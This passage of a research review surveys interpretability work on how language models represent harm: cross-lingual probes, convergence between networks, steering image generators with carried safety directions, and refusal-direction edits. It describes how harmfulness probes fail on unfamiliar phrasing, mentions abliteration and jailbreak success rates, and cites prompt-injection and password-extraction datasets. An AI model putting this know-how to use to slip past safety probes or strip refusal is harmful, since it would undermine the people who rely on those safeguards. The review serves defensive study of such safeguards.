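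Training a separate probe in each language avoids part of this problem, because the probe still works if the direction or threshold differs between languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) did this in 18 languages, pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and length. AUROC was at least 0.85 in most languages but fell close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. In Swahili, probes could still detect harm even though Qwen answered 96% of the harmful requests. Models therefore seem to fail to represent harm in some languages, and to represent it but answer anyway in others. However, the paired requests differ in their harmful phrase, so the probes could be detecting differences in vocabulary.

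### Harm features tied to a language

If a network had one concept of harm for all languages, researchers might be able to change it without changing the language of the reply. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found that this depends on the model. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features in eight languages, then selected the five that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the language of the prompt. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the two sets pointed in partly similar directions, with average cosines of 0.30 and 0.34. In Gemma, they were much closer to independent.

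Because of this overlap, editing harm features could also change the language of a reply. In one experiment on Vietnamese prompts, Upadhyaya and Sikdar deleted features tied to harmless answers and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. In Qwen, where all these features were strongly tied to language, the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. In Llama, where the Vietnamese and Chinese features were nearly unrelated at that layer, the share hardly changed. When they repeated the Qwen experiment with features chosen because they were weakly tied to language, the replies stayed in Vietnamese but safety improved less.

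This counts against the idea that safety is a separate, language-free part of every network. It is weaker evidence about the concept of harm, because the features predict whether the answer will be harmful, and all the prompts were potentially harmful. Late layers determine both what to write and in which language, so some overlap between safety and language is unsurprising there. The study also omits the six languages where Aziz and colleagues found the largest gap in refusals.

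Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that English shared the least with the other languages, which may help with a conflict between two other results. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct machine translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the difference between harmful and harmless means in English, r_en, and in the other language, r_ℓ, and calculated how much of the English difference remained:

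$$R = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

R was below 10% in nearly every case, with one clear exception, Swahili in Llama, at 27%. If scores stayed as spread out as in English, keeping 10% of the distance would reduce an AUROC of 0.99 to about 0.59. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues report for Swahili and Amharic in the same model families. Differences in prompts and layers may fully explain the discrepancy, but the choice of direction may also matter. Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone, whereas pooling ten languages should average out features specific to English. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the pooled direction reduced refusal more than removing the English one.

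### One network, many languages

A multilingual model learns all its languages together, in one set of weights and partly from translations of the same texts. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that such models often use English as an internal intermediate language. If a network converts a Thai request into something close to its English form, then almost any direction fitted in English will work in Thai, even one for an unrelated topic such as cooking. Aziz and colleagues compared their directions with random ones, but that comparison can't rule this out. Directions fitted to irrelevant labels, like those Tsatsos used to study distillation, would make a better control. If those directions transferred just as well, the stability would be due to how the network handles language in general rather than to harm in particular.

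Transfer across languages is therefore evidence that a concept is robust within one network, but not that different networks converge on the same concept, so it is only slight evidence about the natural abstraction hypothesis. The evidence of robustness is moderately strong for well-resourced languages, where probes pass even tests with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and weak for languages such as Amharic.

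Translated prompts also carry the judgments of whoever wrote the English originals, so they can't show whether a model has learned a concept of harm that holds across cultures. Aziz and colleagues came closer to testing this with IndoSafety, a set of Indonesian prompts that native speakers wrote or edited, some about regional separatism and religious sensitivities. Their classifiers missed only about 3% of the harmful prompts specific to the region. But the harmless prompts were again everyday tasks, so the classifiers may simply have flagged sensitive subjects. A fairer test would add neutral questions about separatism, like those a student might ask for a history essay.

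## Carrying a safety direction from language models to image generators

Tests across languages involve only one network at a time, and the twelve-model study fitted a new direction in every network, so neither shows whether one network's harm signal translates into another's. To test that, researchers have to compare activations with unrelated coordinates. Even when two networks' activations have the same number of coordinates, the seventh in one has no particular relation to the seventh in the other.

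### Three ways to compare two networks

Two common methods give both networks the same n inputs and compare how each network arranges them. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a global measure because it uses every pair of inputs. For each network, subtract the mean activation, then build a table K whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. CKA measures how well the two tables match:

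$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B \rangle}{\lVert K_A \rVert \, \lVert K_B \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator rescales the sum so that the score can't exceed 1. A score of 1 means the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation, reflection and overall size.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each input i, let N(i) be the k inputs with the closest activations. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common:

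$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that each activation is a single number and that two networks process six requests:

| Requests | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Two about explosives | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Two about poison | 10, 11 | 20, 21 |
| Two about baking | 20, 21 | 10, 11 |

Every request has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap at k = 1 is perfect. CKA is only 0.25, because the networks arrange the three topics differently. A threshold of 15 separates the dangerous requests from the baking ones in network A, but no single threshold can in network B, because baking lies between explosives and poison. Two networks can therefore have the same nearest neighbours without sharing a harm direction.

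The third method is to fit a map from one network's activation space to the other's, using inputs that both have processed, and then check whether something found in the first network still works after mapping. This is the most useful of the three for studying harm, because CKA and neighbour overlap summarise a whole collection of inputs, few of which may involve harm.

### Do networks converge in general?

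*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) started the current debate. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. They gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each image and its caption, they measured how much the 10 nearest neighbours in the vision model overlapped with those in the language model. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

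*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that such trends partly reflect the size of the networks, because wide networks get higher CKA scores even when their activations are unrelated. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected CKA score for randomly paired inputs as √(d_A d_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and d is a network's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which its activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, two networks would score about 0.05 by chance if each had an effective dimension of 50, and 0.39 if each had 400. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared. Here it is about 0.01, regardless of network width.

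Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions many times and recomputed the highest score after each shuffle. They took a threshold τ that only about 5% of these chance scores exceed, and rescaled the real score s:

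$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right)$$

The correction can reverse a ranking. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, while a raw score of 0.45 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.39.

Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close together but show little sign of converging on the overall arrangement. They also found no agreement on the distances between neighbours.

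In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. The paper added a global measure that also ignores distances. It counts the links shared by the two networks' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This overlap also generally rose with model size after calibration, so the paper concluded that networks converge globally too, but much more on which inputs are related than on how far apart they are.

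To test the part about distances, they weighted each shared link by exp(−|log D_A − log D_B|/τ), where D_A and D_B are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and τ now sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network counts for 0.39 instead of 1. At that setting, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. The scores also rose less steeply with model size as the penalty became stricter, which is more informative than the drop itself because any such penalty must lower the scores.

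Neither conclusion is secure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because replacing a longer link with that one would otherwise shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links the networks' trees share, so the new global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also found that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of Llama models, this calibration changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85, whereas calibrated CKA at a fixed layer kept the original sign. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge globally.

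Agreement about neighbours may also be fairly coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection used to find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. For one pair of a language model and a vision model, overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in large collections. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be the only other car, whichever model is used. In a large one, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

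Some of that fall is unavoidable, because ten neighbours in a larger collection cover a smaller region. When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of ten neighbours, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They consider the broad agreement unsurprising because the models learned from overlapping internet data.

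Networks may agree on coarse distinctions about harm but not on fine ones. Most networks would probably separate a bloody scene from a picnic, because the two belong to different broad categories. The difference between killing a person and killing a Python process is finer, and general agreement between networks may not extend to it.

### A direction fitted in one network and used in another

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether networks share a concept of harm in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* They fitted a safety direction in a language model, translated it into the activation space of an image generator, and checked whether it made the generator's pictures safer. The source language models were Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3.5 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

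They began with 1,000 pairs of prompts, each describing the same scene with and without an unsafe element. In one pair, a man lying still on a city sidewalk at night becomes a bloodied corpse. If h_s(x) is the language model's final-layer activation for prompt x, averaged over its tokens, the safety direction is

$$v_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_s(x_i^{\text{safe}}) - h_s(x_i^{\text{unsafe}})\right]$$

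It points from unsafe to safe, the reverse of a harmfulness direction.

Next they fitted a map using 27,000 benign texts, a mixture of Wikipedia text and harmless image captions. They ran each text through both the language model and the generator's text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into activations for the image-making part. After subtracting the means, they put the activations into two matrices, H_s for the source and H_t for the target, and looked for the matrix W that best turns one into the other:

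$$W = \arg\min_{W}\; \lVert W H_s - H_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term, a ridge penalty, keeps the entries of W small. They also tried a small neural network and a stricter map that is as close to a pure rotation as the two sizes allow.

Finally, they applied the map to the safety direction, corrected its length, and added it to the activation of every token in the target:

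$$v_t = \beta\,\lVert v_s \rVert\,\frac{W v_s}{\lVert W v_s \rVert}, \qquad h_t' = h_t + \alpha v_t$$

Here β is the typical size of a benign activation in the target divided by its typical size in the source, and α sets the strength of the push. The length correction helped because a map fitted only on benign text can shrink or stretch other directions arbitrarily.

A small example shows how benign text can be enough to fit the map. Suppose one benign text is at (1, 0) in the source and (0, 2) in the target, and another is at (0, 1) in the source and (−2, 0) in the target. The map is then a quarter turn that doubles every length, and it sends a safety direction of (3, 4) to (−8, 6), although the target has processed no unsafe text. But if the benign texts varied only in the first number, they would provide no information about how to map the second, and the ridge penalty would make the map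 drop it. The same direction would then map to roughly (0, 6).

So the method can transfer only the part of a safety direction that lies along dimensions where benign text also varies. This restricts it little in practice, since ordinary writing mentions blood, weapons and bodies, and the Wikipedia text presumably includes wars and murders. But it suggests that the method mostly transfers ordinary information about content, rather than a special signal that appears only when something is harmful.

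### What happened to the pictures

Poppi and colleagues tested four image generators on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. They counted a picture as unsafe if either of two automatic detectors flagged it, one for nudity and one for broader content such as gore. For comparison, they also tested a random vector and a "native" direction fitted in each generator using the unsafe prompts.

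The table gives the share of unsafe pictures, followed by FID, a measure of how much pictures made from harmless captions differ statistically from reference images. Lower is better for both. The carried directions come from Llama.

| Generator | Unsteered | Native direction | Carried, ridge map | Carried, rotation-like map | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7%, 29.2 | 8.5%, 35.3 | 11.0%, 35.5 | 3.8%, 34.4 | 28.1%, 31.8 |
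| Flux1-Dev | 28.6%, 34.5 | 9.6%, 43.5 | 12.4%, 42.4 | 3.5%, 49.1 | 29.9%, 36.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4%, 31.5 | 16.3%, 34.6 | 17.1%, 33.9 | 8.7%, 43.1 | 22.2%, 42.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4%, 31.7 | 9.1%, 42.1 | 10.5%, 42.2 | 0.2%, 73.5 | 17.1%, 45.8 |

With the ridge map, the carried direction came within 3 percentage points of the native one in every generator and had almost the same effect on picture quality. Benign text alone was therefore enough to find a direction in the target about as useful as one fitted on unsafe examples. The small neural network did about as well as the ridge map, so the relevant relation between the two spaces seems to be mostly linear.

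The rotation-like map appears to work even better, but part of its advantage comes from degrading the images. In Z-Image-Turbo it nearly eliminated unsafe pictures, but FID more than doubled, and detectors find less to flag in a badly degraded picture. In Flux1-Schnell, however, it beat the native direction on both measures. This result shows that the native direction is not an upper bound on performance, although Poppi and colleagues describe it as one. The average difference between safe and unsafe prompts is only one reasonable choice of direction, and a better one may exist in the same space.

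The random vector barely changed the share of unsafe pictures in either Flux generator. In Qwen-Image, however, it lowered that share by 16 points, compared with 21 for the ridge-mapped direction, and in Z-Image-Turbo by 13 points, compared with 20. The random vector also harmed quality more, so the safety direction still had an effect that a random one couldn't match. But the Flux results are much clearer evidence that the specific direction matters.

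Poppi and colleagues also built a cruder direction from the target encoder's activation on a string of six category names. This direction cut the share of unsafe pictures from Flux1-Schnell to 14.9%, about three quarters of the reduction that the native direction achieved. It did not have this effect in Qwen-Image or Z-Image-Turbo. At least in Flux, naming the unwanted subjects provides much of the benefit without comparing matched scenes.

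The method also worked on Wan2.2, a video generator. The share of unsafe videos fell from about 75% to about 7% as the strength of the push changed from −3 to 5. The 75% figure overstates the rate without any push, because a negative push moves the prompt toward unsafe content. But since the direction works both ways, it is less likely to be reducing unsafe output merely by breaking the generator.

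Safety directions from larger language models did not clearly work better. A direction from a Qwen model with three times as many parameters gave nearly the same results, and those from larger Llama and Mistral models preserved the images better but left more unsafe content. If more capable networks were converging on a shared concept of harm, one might expect their directions to transfer better. But the comparison tested only one image generator, and the larger models' directions may have had a weaker effect overall.

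### Text encoders on both sides

Poppi and colleagues steered only the generators' text encoders, so the map always runs from one text model's activations to another's, rather than from language to vision. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, and Z-Image-Turbo uses the language model Qwen3. The Flux generators use T5-XXL, an older Google model trained on text, together with a second encoder that Poppi and colleagues did not steer. Wan2.2 uses a multilingual relative of T5.

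The image-making network had already learned to turn its encoder's activations into pictures. If steering moves the activations for "bloodied corpse" toward those for "man lying still", the picture will look more like a man lying still. Rewriting the prompt would have much the same effect. The cleaner pictures therefore show that the translated direction changed the description as intended, but not that the image-making network has a concept of harm.

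Qwen3.5 comes from the same developer as the text encoders in two of the generators. With the ridge map, it was the most effective of the three sources for those two generators, though by only 0.4 to 2 points, and the least effective for the two Flux generators, by about 4 points. That pattern might reflect similarities between models from the same developer. It may also reflect weaker steering, since the Qwen direction also did the least damage to picture quality in Flux.

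Translation between text models isn't specific to harm either. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary of features for four base models from different developers. It explained 96.6% as much of the variation in their activations as separate dictionaries did. Their training method rewards agreement, so this shows that a common description is possible, not that each model would develop it independently. The shared features also affected the models' outputs differently, with effect scores correlating at only 0.48 on average between models. This fits the earlier finding that Llama and OLMo connect harm to refusal in different ways.

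Poppi and colleagues' method also works for subjects unrelated to harm. They built pairs of captions with and without a named celebrity or brand, replacing "a person" with "Taylor Swift", for example, or "shoes" with "Adidas shoes". The carried directions removed these subjects from pictures while leaving the rest of the scene largely intact. The paper reports only example pictures, without success rates, but the test is close to the control missing from the studies of translated prompts. It suggests that the map carries content in general, not only a concept of harm.

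The prompt pairs also limit what "safety" can mean here, because the two prompts in a pair differ in what the picture would show, not in the requester's aim. A news editor illustrating a murder report and a person trying to frighten a neighbour might both ask for the corpse on the sidewalk, and the direction's effect would be the same for both requests. Of the four meanings of harm, the direction tracks a disturbing subject much more than a harmful aim.

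### Copying a vector without a map

If two networks arrange their activations in unrelated coordinates, copying a direction straight from one to the other should fail. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, found a pair for which it works. They took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, usually at the last token of the prompt, and chose the layer where it most increased refusal. It is therefore closer to a refusal direction than to a pure harmfulness direction. Then they edited the weight matrices that write into the activations:

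$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top}$$

Here ŝ is the direction scaled to length one, and w̄ is the average row of W. For a typical input, the edit adds a small component along ŝ. This is roughly the opposite of abliteration, which removes that component.

Abu Shairah and colleagues swapped the vectors of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, whose activations have the same size. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded:

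| Edited model | No edit | Its own vector | The other model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

The smaller model did better with the larger one's vector than with its own. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed, so the edit hadn't simply broken the model. The experiment did not include a random vector, which would have been a valuable check given the effect one had on Qwen-Image.

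The result is surprising because a network doesn't have to store a concept of harm in any particular coordinates. Reordering the numbers in a network's activations, and reordering the weights to match, gives a network with exactly the same outputs. Two networks that start from separate random weights could therefore learn the same concept from the same text but store it in different coordinates. Similar training data alone probably doesn't explain why the vectors could be swapped. It would make sense if some of the weights had a common origin, but Abu Shairah and colleagues don't determine the cause.

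Shared weights explain the similar case of base and tuned models. Tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a direction from one can often be used in the other without a map between them. Such transfers are evidence of the models' common origin, but little evidence that independently trained models converge on the same directions.

A failed copy is just as hard to interpret, because a vector copied without converting it to the second model's coordinates would fail even if both models had identical concepts. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a vector copied this way from LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked words, had no effect in Llama-3-8B. The paper takes this as evidence against a safety direction common to all models, but a difference in coordinates could also explain it.

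Different companies trained Llama, Mistral and T5 separately, so common descent can't explain the transfers from Llama and Mistral to T5. Those transfers needed a fitted map, but they show that a direction in one network can be translated into a useful direction in another. This makes Poppi and colleagues' study better evidence of convergence than the Qwen swap or the twelve-model study.

Transferring a safety direction from language models to image generators doesn't show why the networks agree. All of them learned from large amounts of human writing, in which corpses and weapons appear in similar contexts, and the captions used to train image generators also come from people. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this agreement, but so does the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which attributes it to shared data and pressures.

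A harder test would use the same procedure to carry the direction from a language model to a vision model that learned from images without any text, such as DINOv2, one of the vision models in Koepke and colleagues' experiments. A researcher could fit the map between the two models using captioned photographs, then check whether the carried direction separates violent photographs from peaceful ones of similar scenes, and whether it does so better than carried directions for brands or celebrities. Only the language model would have learned from text, although people would still have chosen what to photograph.

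## Probes that fail on unfamiliar prompts

A harm direction that transfers from one network to another can still fail on prompts written in a different style. Researchers found most of the directions described so far using a few similar collections of blunt requests, and mostly tested them on similar collections. Many probes have failed when researchers tested them on less similar collections.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the Wang team that compared refusal across languages) report some of the worst failures. They used seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a support vector machine on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. This standard classifier looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups.

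Probe accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested these probes on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and on Dolly, a collection of everyday questions and tasks.

| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
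|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

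Each new collection contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so chance is not 50%. A probe that called everything harmless would catch 0% of HarmBench and wrongly flag 0% of Dolly. A badly placed threshold could therefore explain a low detection rate, as it partly did in the poorly resourced languages. But the false alarms suggest that some probes also separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly. With BeaverTails as the training set, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama flagged harmless Dolly prompts slightly more often than harmful HarmBench ones. With ForbiddenQuestions, the same was true in six of the seven models. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful requests but would probably also flag many harmless ones.

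### Words and sentence patterns

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned superficial patterns, and they first compared them with a classifier that sees only word counts. This classifier, naive Bayes, gives a prompt the score

$$\sum_{w}\log\frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})}$$

where the sum runs over the prompt's words. A word that is ten times as common in the harmful training prompts adds log 10, and a word that is equally common in both sets adds nothing. On familiar data, versions that counted single words or pairs of neighbouring words were right 84 to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%.

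This shows that the familiar data are easy, but not that the probes rely on word counts, since two classifiers can score equally well using different information. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, were already 94 to 98% accurate, which also suggests that the data are easy.

A second experiment tested the effect of sentence patterns more directly. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca with Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on ordinary test prompts but only 20.6% accurate on the harmless versions of the AdvBench prompts, about four in five of which it flagged as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased these versions to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy rose to 96.0%.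 Results were similar for the Gemma and Qwen models, although Gemma's accuracy recovered only to 82.7%.

AdvBench's phrasing is evidently enough to trigger this probe, but two details make it harder to conclude that the probe ignores harm altogether. First, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for replacements that sounded or looked like the originals, so some cleaned requests may have been strange sentences unlike anything in the harmless training set. One of their examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Second, they paraphrased only the cleaned requests, so they didn't test whether the probe would still flag harmful requests after the same kind of paraphrase. If it had, it would have been detecting content as well as phrasing.

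Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on the harmless XSTest prompts, which use alarming words innocently, and the probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of them. So the probes respond to vocabulary as well as sentence patterns.

### Questions and commands

In the cross-dataset test, the probes may also have learned to tell questions from commands, a shortcut that Wang and colleagues did not control for. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, many beginning with "How can I" or "Can you give me". PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit for testing AI systems, lists 390 of them, 30 for each of 13 kinds of prohibited use. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* from pairs of questions and answers, so its harmful prompts are probably mostly questions too. Alpaca, the harmless training set, consists mostly of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy".

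A probe could therefore do well on the familiar data by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless. It would then fail on AdvBench, where a typical request is a command such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally". If BeaverTails contains a few commands, this would also explain why training on ForbiddenQuestions produced a worse probe than training on BeaverTails in every model.

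But sentence form can't be the whole explanation. Dolly includes many questions, such as "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?", and a probe that detected only questions would presumably have flagged more than 5 to 21% of it. The experiment with cleaned requests also used AdvBench and Alpaca, which are both mostly commands. The probes more likely combined several cues that occurred together in the training data.

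An invented example shows how such a probe can fail even if the network represents harm perfectly. Suppose each activation has three numbers, each 1 or 0, for whether the request is a question, whether it contains the word "I", and whether it is harmful. Every harmful training request resembles the first row of the table, and every harmless one resembles the second. The mean harmful activation minus the mean harmless one is (1, 1, 1), so a request's score is the sum of its three numbers (ignoring the usual scaling), and the threshold is 1.5.

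| Request | Activation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I forge a prescription?" | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | Harmful |
| "Name the primary colours" | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Harmless |
| "Write a guide to forging prescriptions" | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | Harmless (wrong) |
| "What is hardwood?" | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | Harmless |
| "How can I descale a kettle?" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | Harmful (wrong) |

Much like the real probes, this one misses harmful commands and flags only some harmless questions. If we add the forging guide to the harmful training requests and the kettle question to the harmless ones, the means become (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), their difference is (0, 0, 1), and the new probe classifies all five requests correctly. The network is the same in both cases. The first probe failed because its training data did not separate harm from the other two cues.

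Wang and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happened. They asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. Llama-3.1-8B classified 99.5% of HarmBench and all of Dolly correctly, while a probe on the same model caught 29% of HarmBench and wrongly flagged 14% of Dolly. All three models scored at least 96.5% on every collection. Wang and colleagues accept that the models can recognise harmful requests, and they attribute the failure to the probes.

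However, asking the models directly was an easy test because the harmful requests were blunt and the harmless ones had nothing to do with danger. The models could have succeeded by recognising dangerous topics. A model might also assess whether a request is harmful only when asked to, so the information may be absent when it processes the request normally.

Llorente-Saguer's directions, which caught about 60% of HarmBench prompts, are unlikely to have relied on sentence form, because AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mostly of commands. The two studies also differ in how they pooled activations and set thresholds. Llorente-Saguer chose the threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the test prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the threshold from training. But a better threshold is unlikely to have helped a probe that flagged harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate.

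HarmBench, like AdvBench, consists mostly of commands, so a direction that partly detects AdvBench's phrasing could still transfer successfully to HarmBench. A more informative test would train a probe on harmful and harmless commands and test it on harmful and harmless questions, or the reverse.

Better-matched training data only partly solve the problem. The XSTest probes were trained on harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos also tested them on OR-Bench, a newer collection that includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. The AUROCs of probes on the base models fell from about 0.9 to between 0.67 and 0.84, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest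 prompts, the probes caught only 19 to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts.

These probes had only 450 training prompts, and OR-Bench's moderation process may have mislabeled some of its prompts. Even so, the probes failed to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that look harmful, a distinction that training on XSTest should have taught them.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a much more varied training set of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With ordinary cross-validation, a researcher shuffles all the prompts together and tests on a random fifth, so every test prompt comes from a dataset that the probe has already seen. Fomin instead trained a probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. These are the AUROCs:

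| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes lose a lot of accuracy but do not collapse as they did in Wang and colleagues' test. The right-hand figures may be slightly too low, because Fomin pooled scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may not match.

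Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can get their labels right just by recognising the source. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source, and it was 89.1% accurate on Llama's activations and 96.6% accurate on features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from them. But on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts more evenly, the probe's accuracy still fell by 12.5 percentage points when Fomin left each one out of training.

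To find features tied to particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe, w_j, with its weight in a probe trained without dataset i:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight stays about the same whichever dataset is left out has an r_j near 1. If the weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, r_j is 0.03, and the feature was useful almost entirely because of that dataset. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in each model, 14 in Llama and 22 in Gemma had an r_j below 0.5. The 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and reasonable alternatives would put the share in Llama anywhere from 14% to 56%.

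Removing those 14 features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.001, because other features took over their role. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identify the source lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by an average of 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. So some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to detect malicious prompts. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some datasets more weight and training a network to hide the source, and none improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

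"Malicious" is a much broader category here than "harmful", which limits what these results imply about a concept of harm. One dataset has about 10,000 attempts to make a chatbot reveal a secret password, though revealing it would hurt nobody. Others contain instructions for an AI agent hidden in emails or web data. A probe that tracked harm perfectly could reasonably leave many of these prompts unflagged.

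The results on plainly harmful requests are more relevant, and they are uneven. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Fomin's version of HarmBench was probably harder than Llorente-Saguer's, because it had 400 requests, some with a passage of context, rather than 200 standard ones. Accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell from 71% when one of the two collections was left out to 45% when both were, so training on the similar requests in HarmBench probably helped the probe on AdvBench.

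Detection on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65% when Fomin read the activation at the end of the whole prompt instead of at the end of the user's message. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the whole prompt group by whether the model refuses, so the probe may have been detecting that the model was about to refuse.

Probes trained in the same way also generalised differently in different networks. On a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the instructions and the probe on Qwen3.5-2B caught none. If networks shared a single concept of malicious input and the probes found it, the probes should succeed and fail on more of the same datasets. However, the probes used different layers in different models, and the smaller model may not have understood these prompts.

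Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and the study compares its probes with rival detectors, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. But the main result reflects poorly on the kind of detector Fomin builds. Fomin's probe also did worse than Meta's Llama Guard on plainly harmful requests, catching 69.7% of them compared with 97.4%, and it raised more false alarms.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

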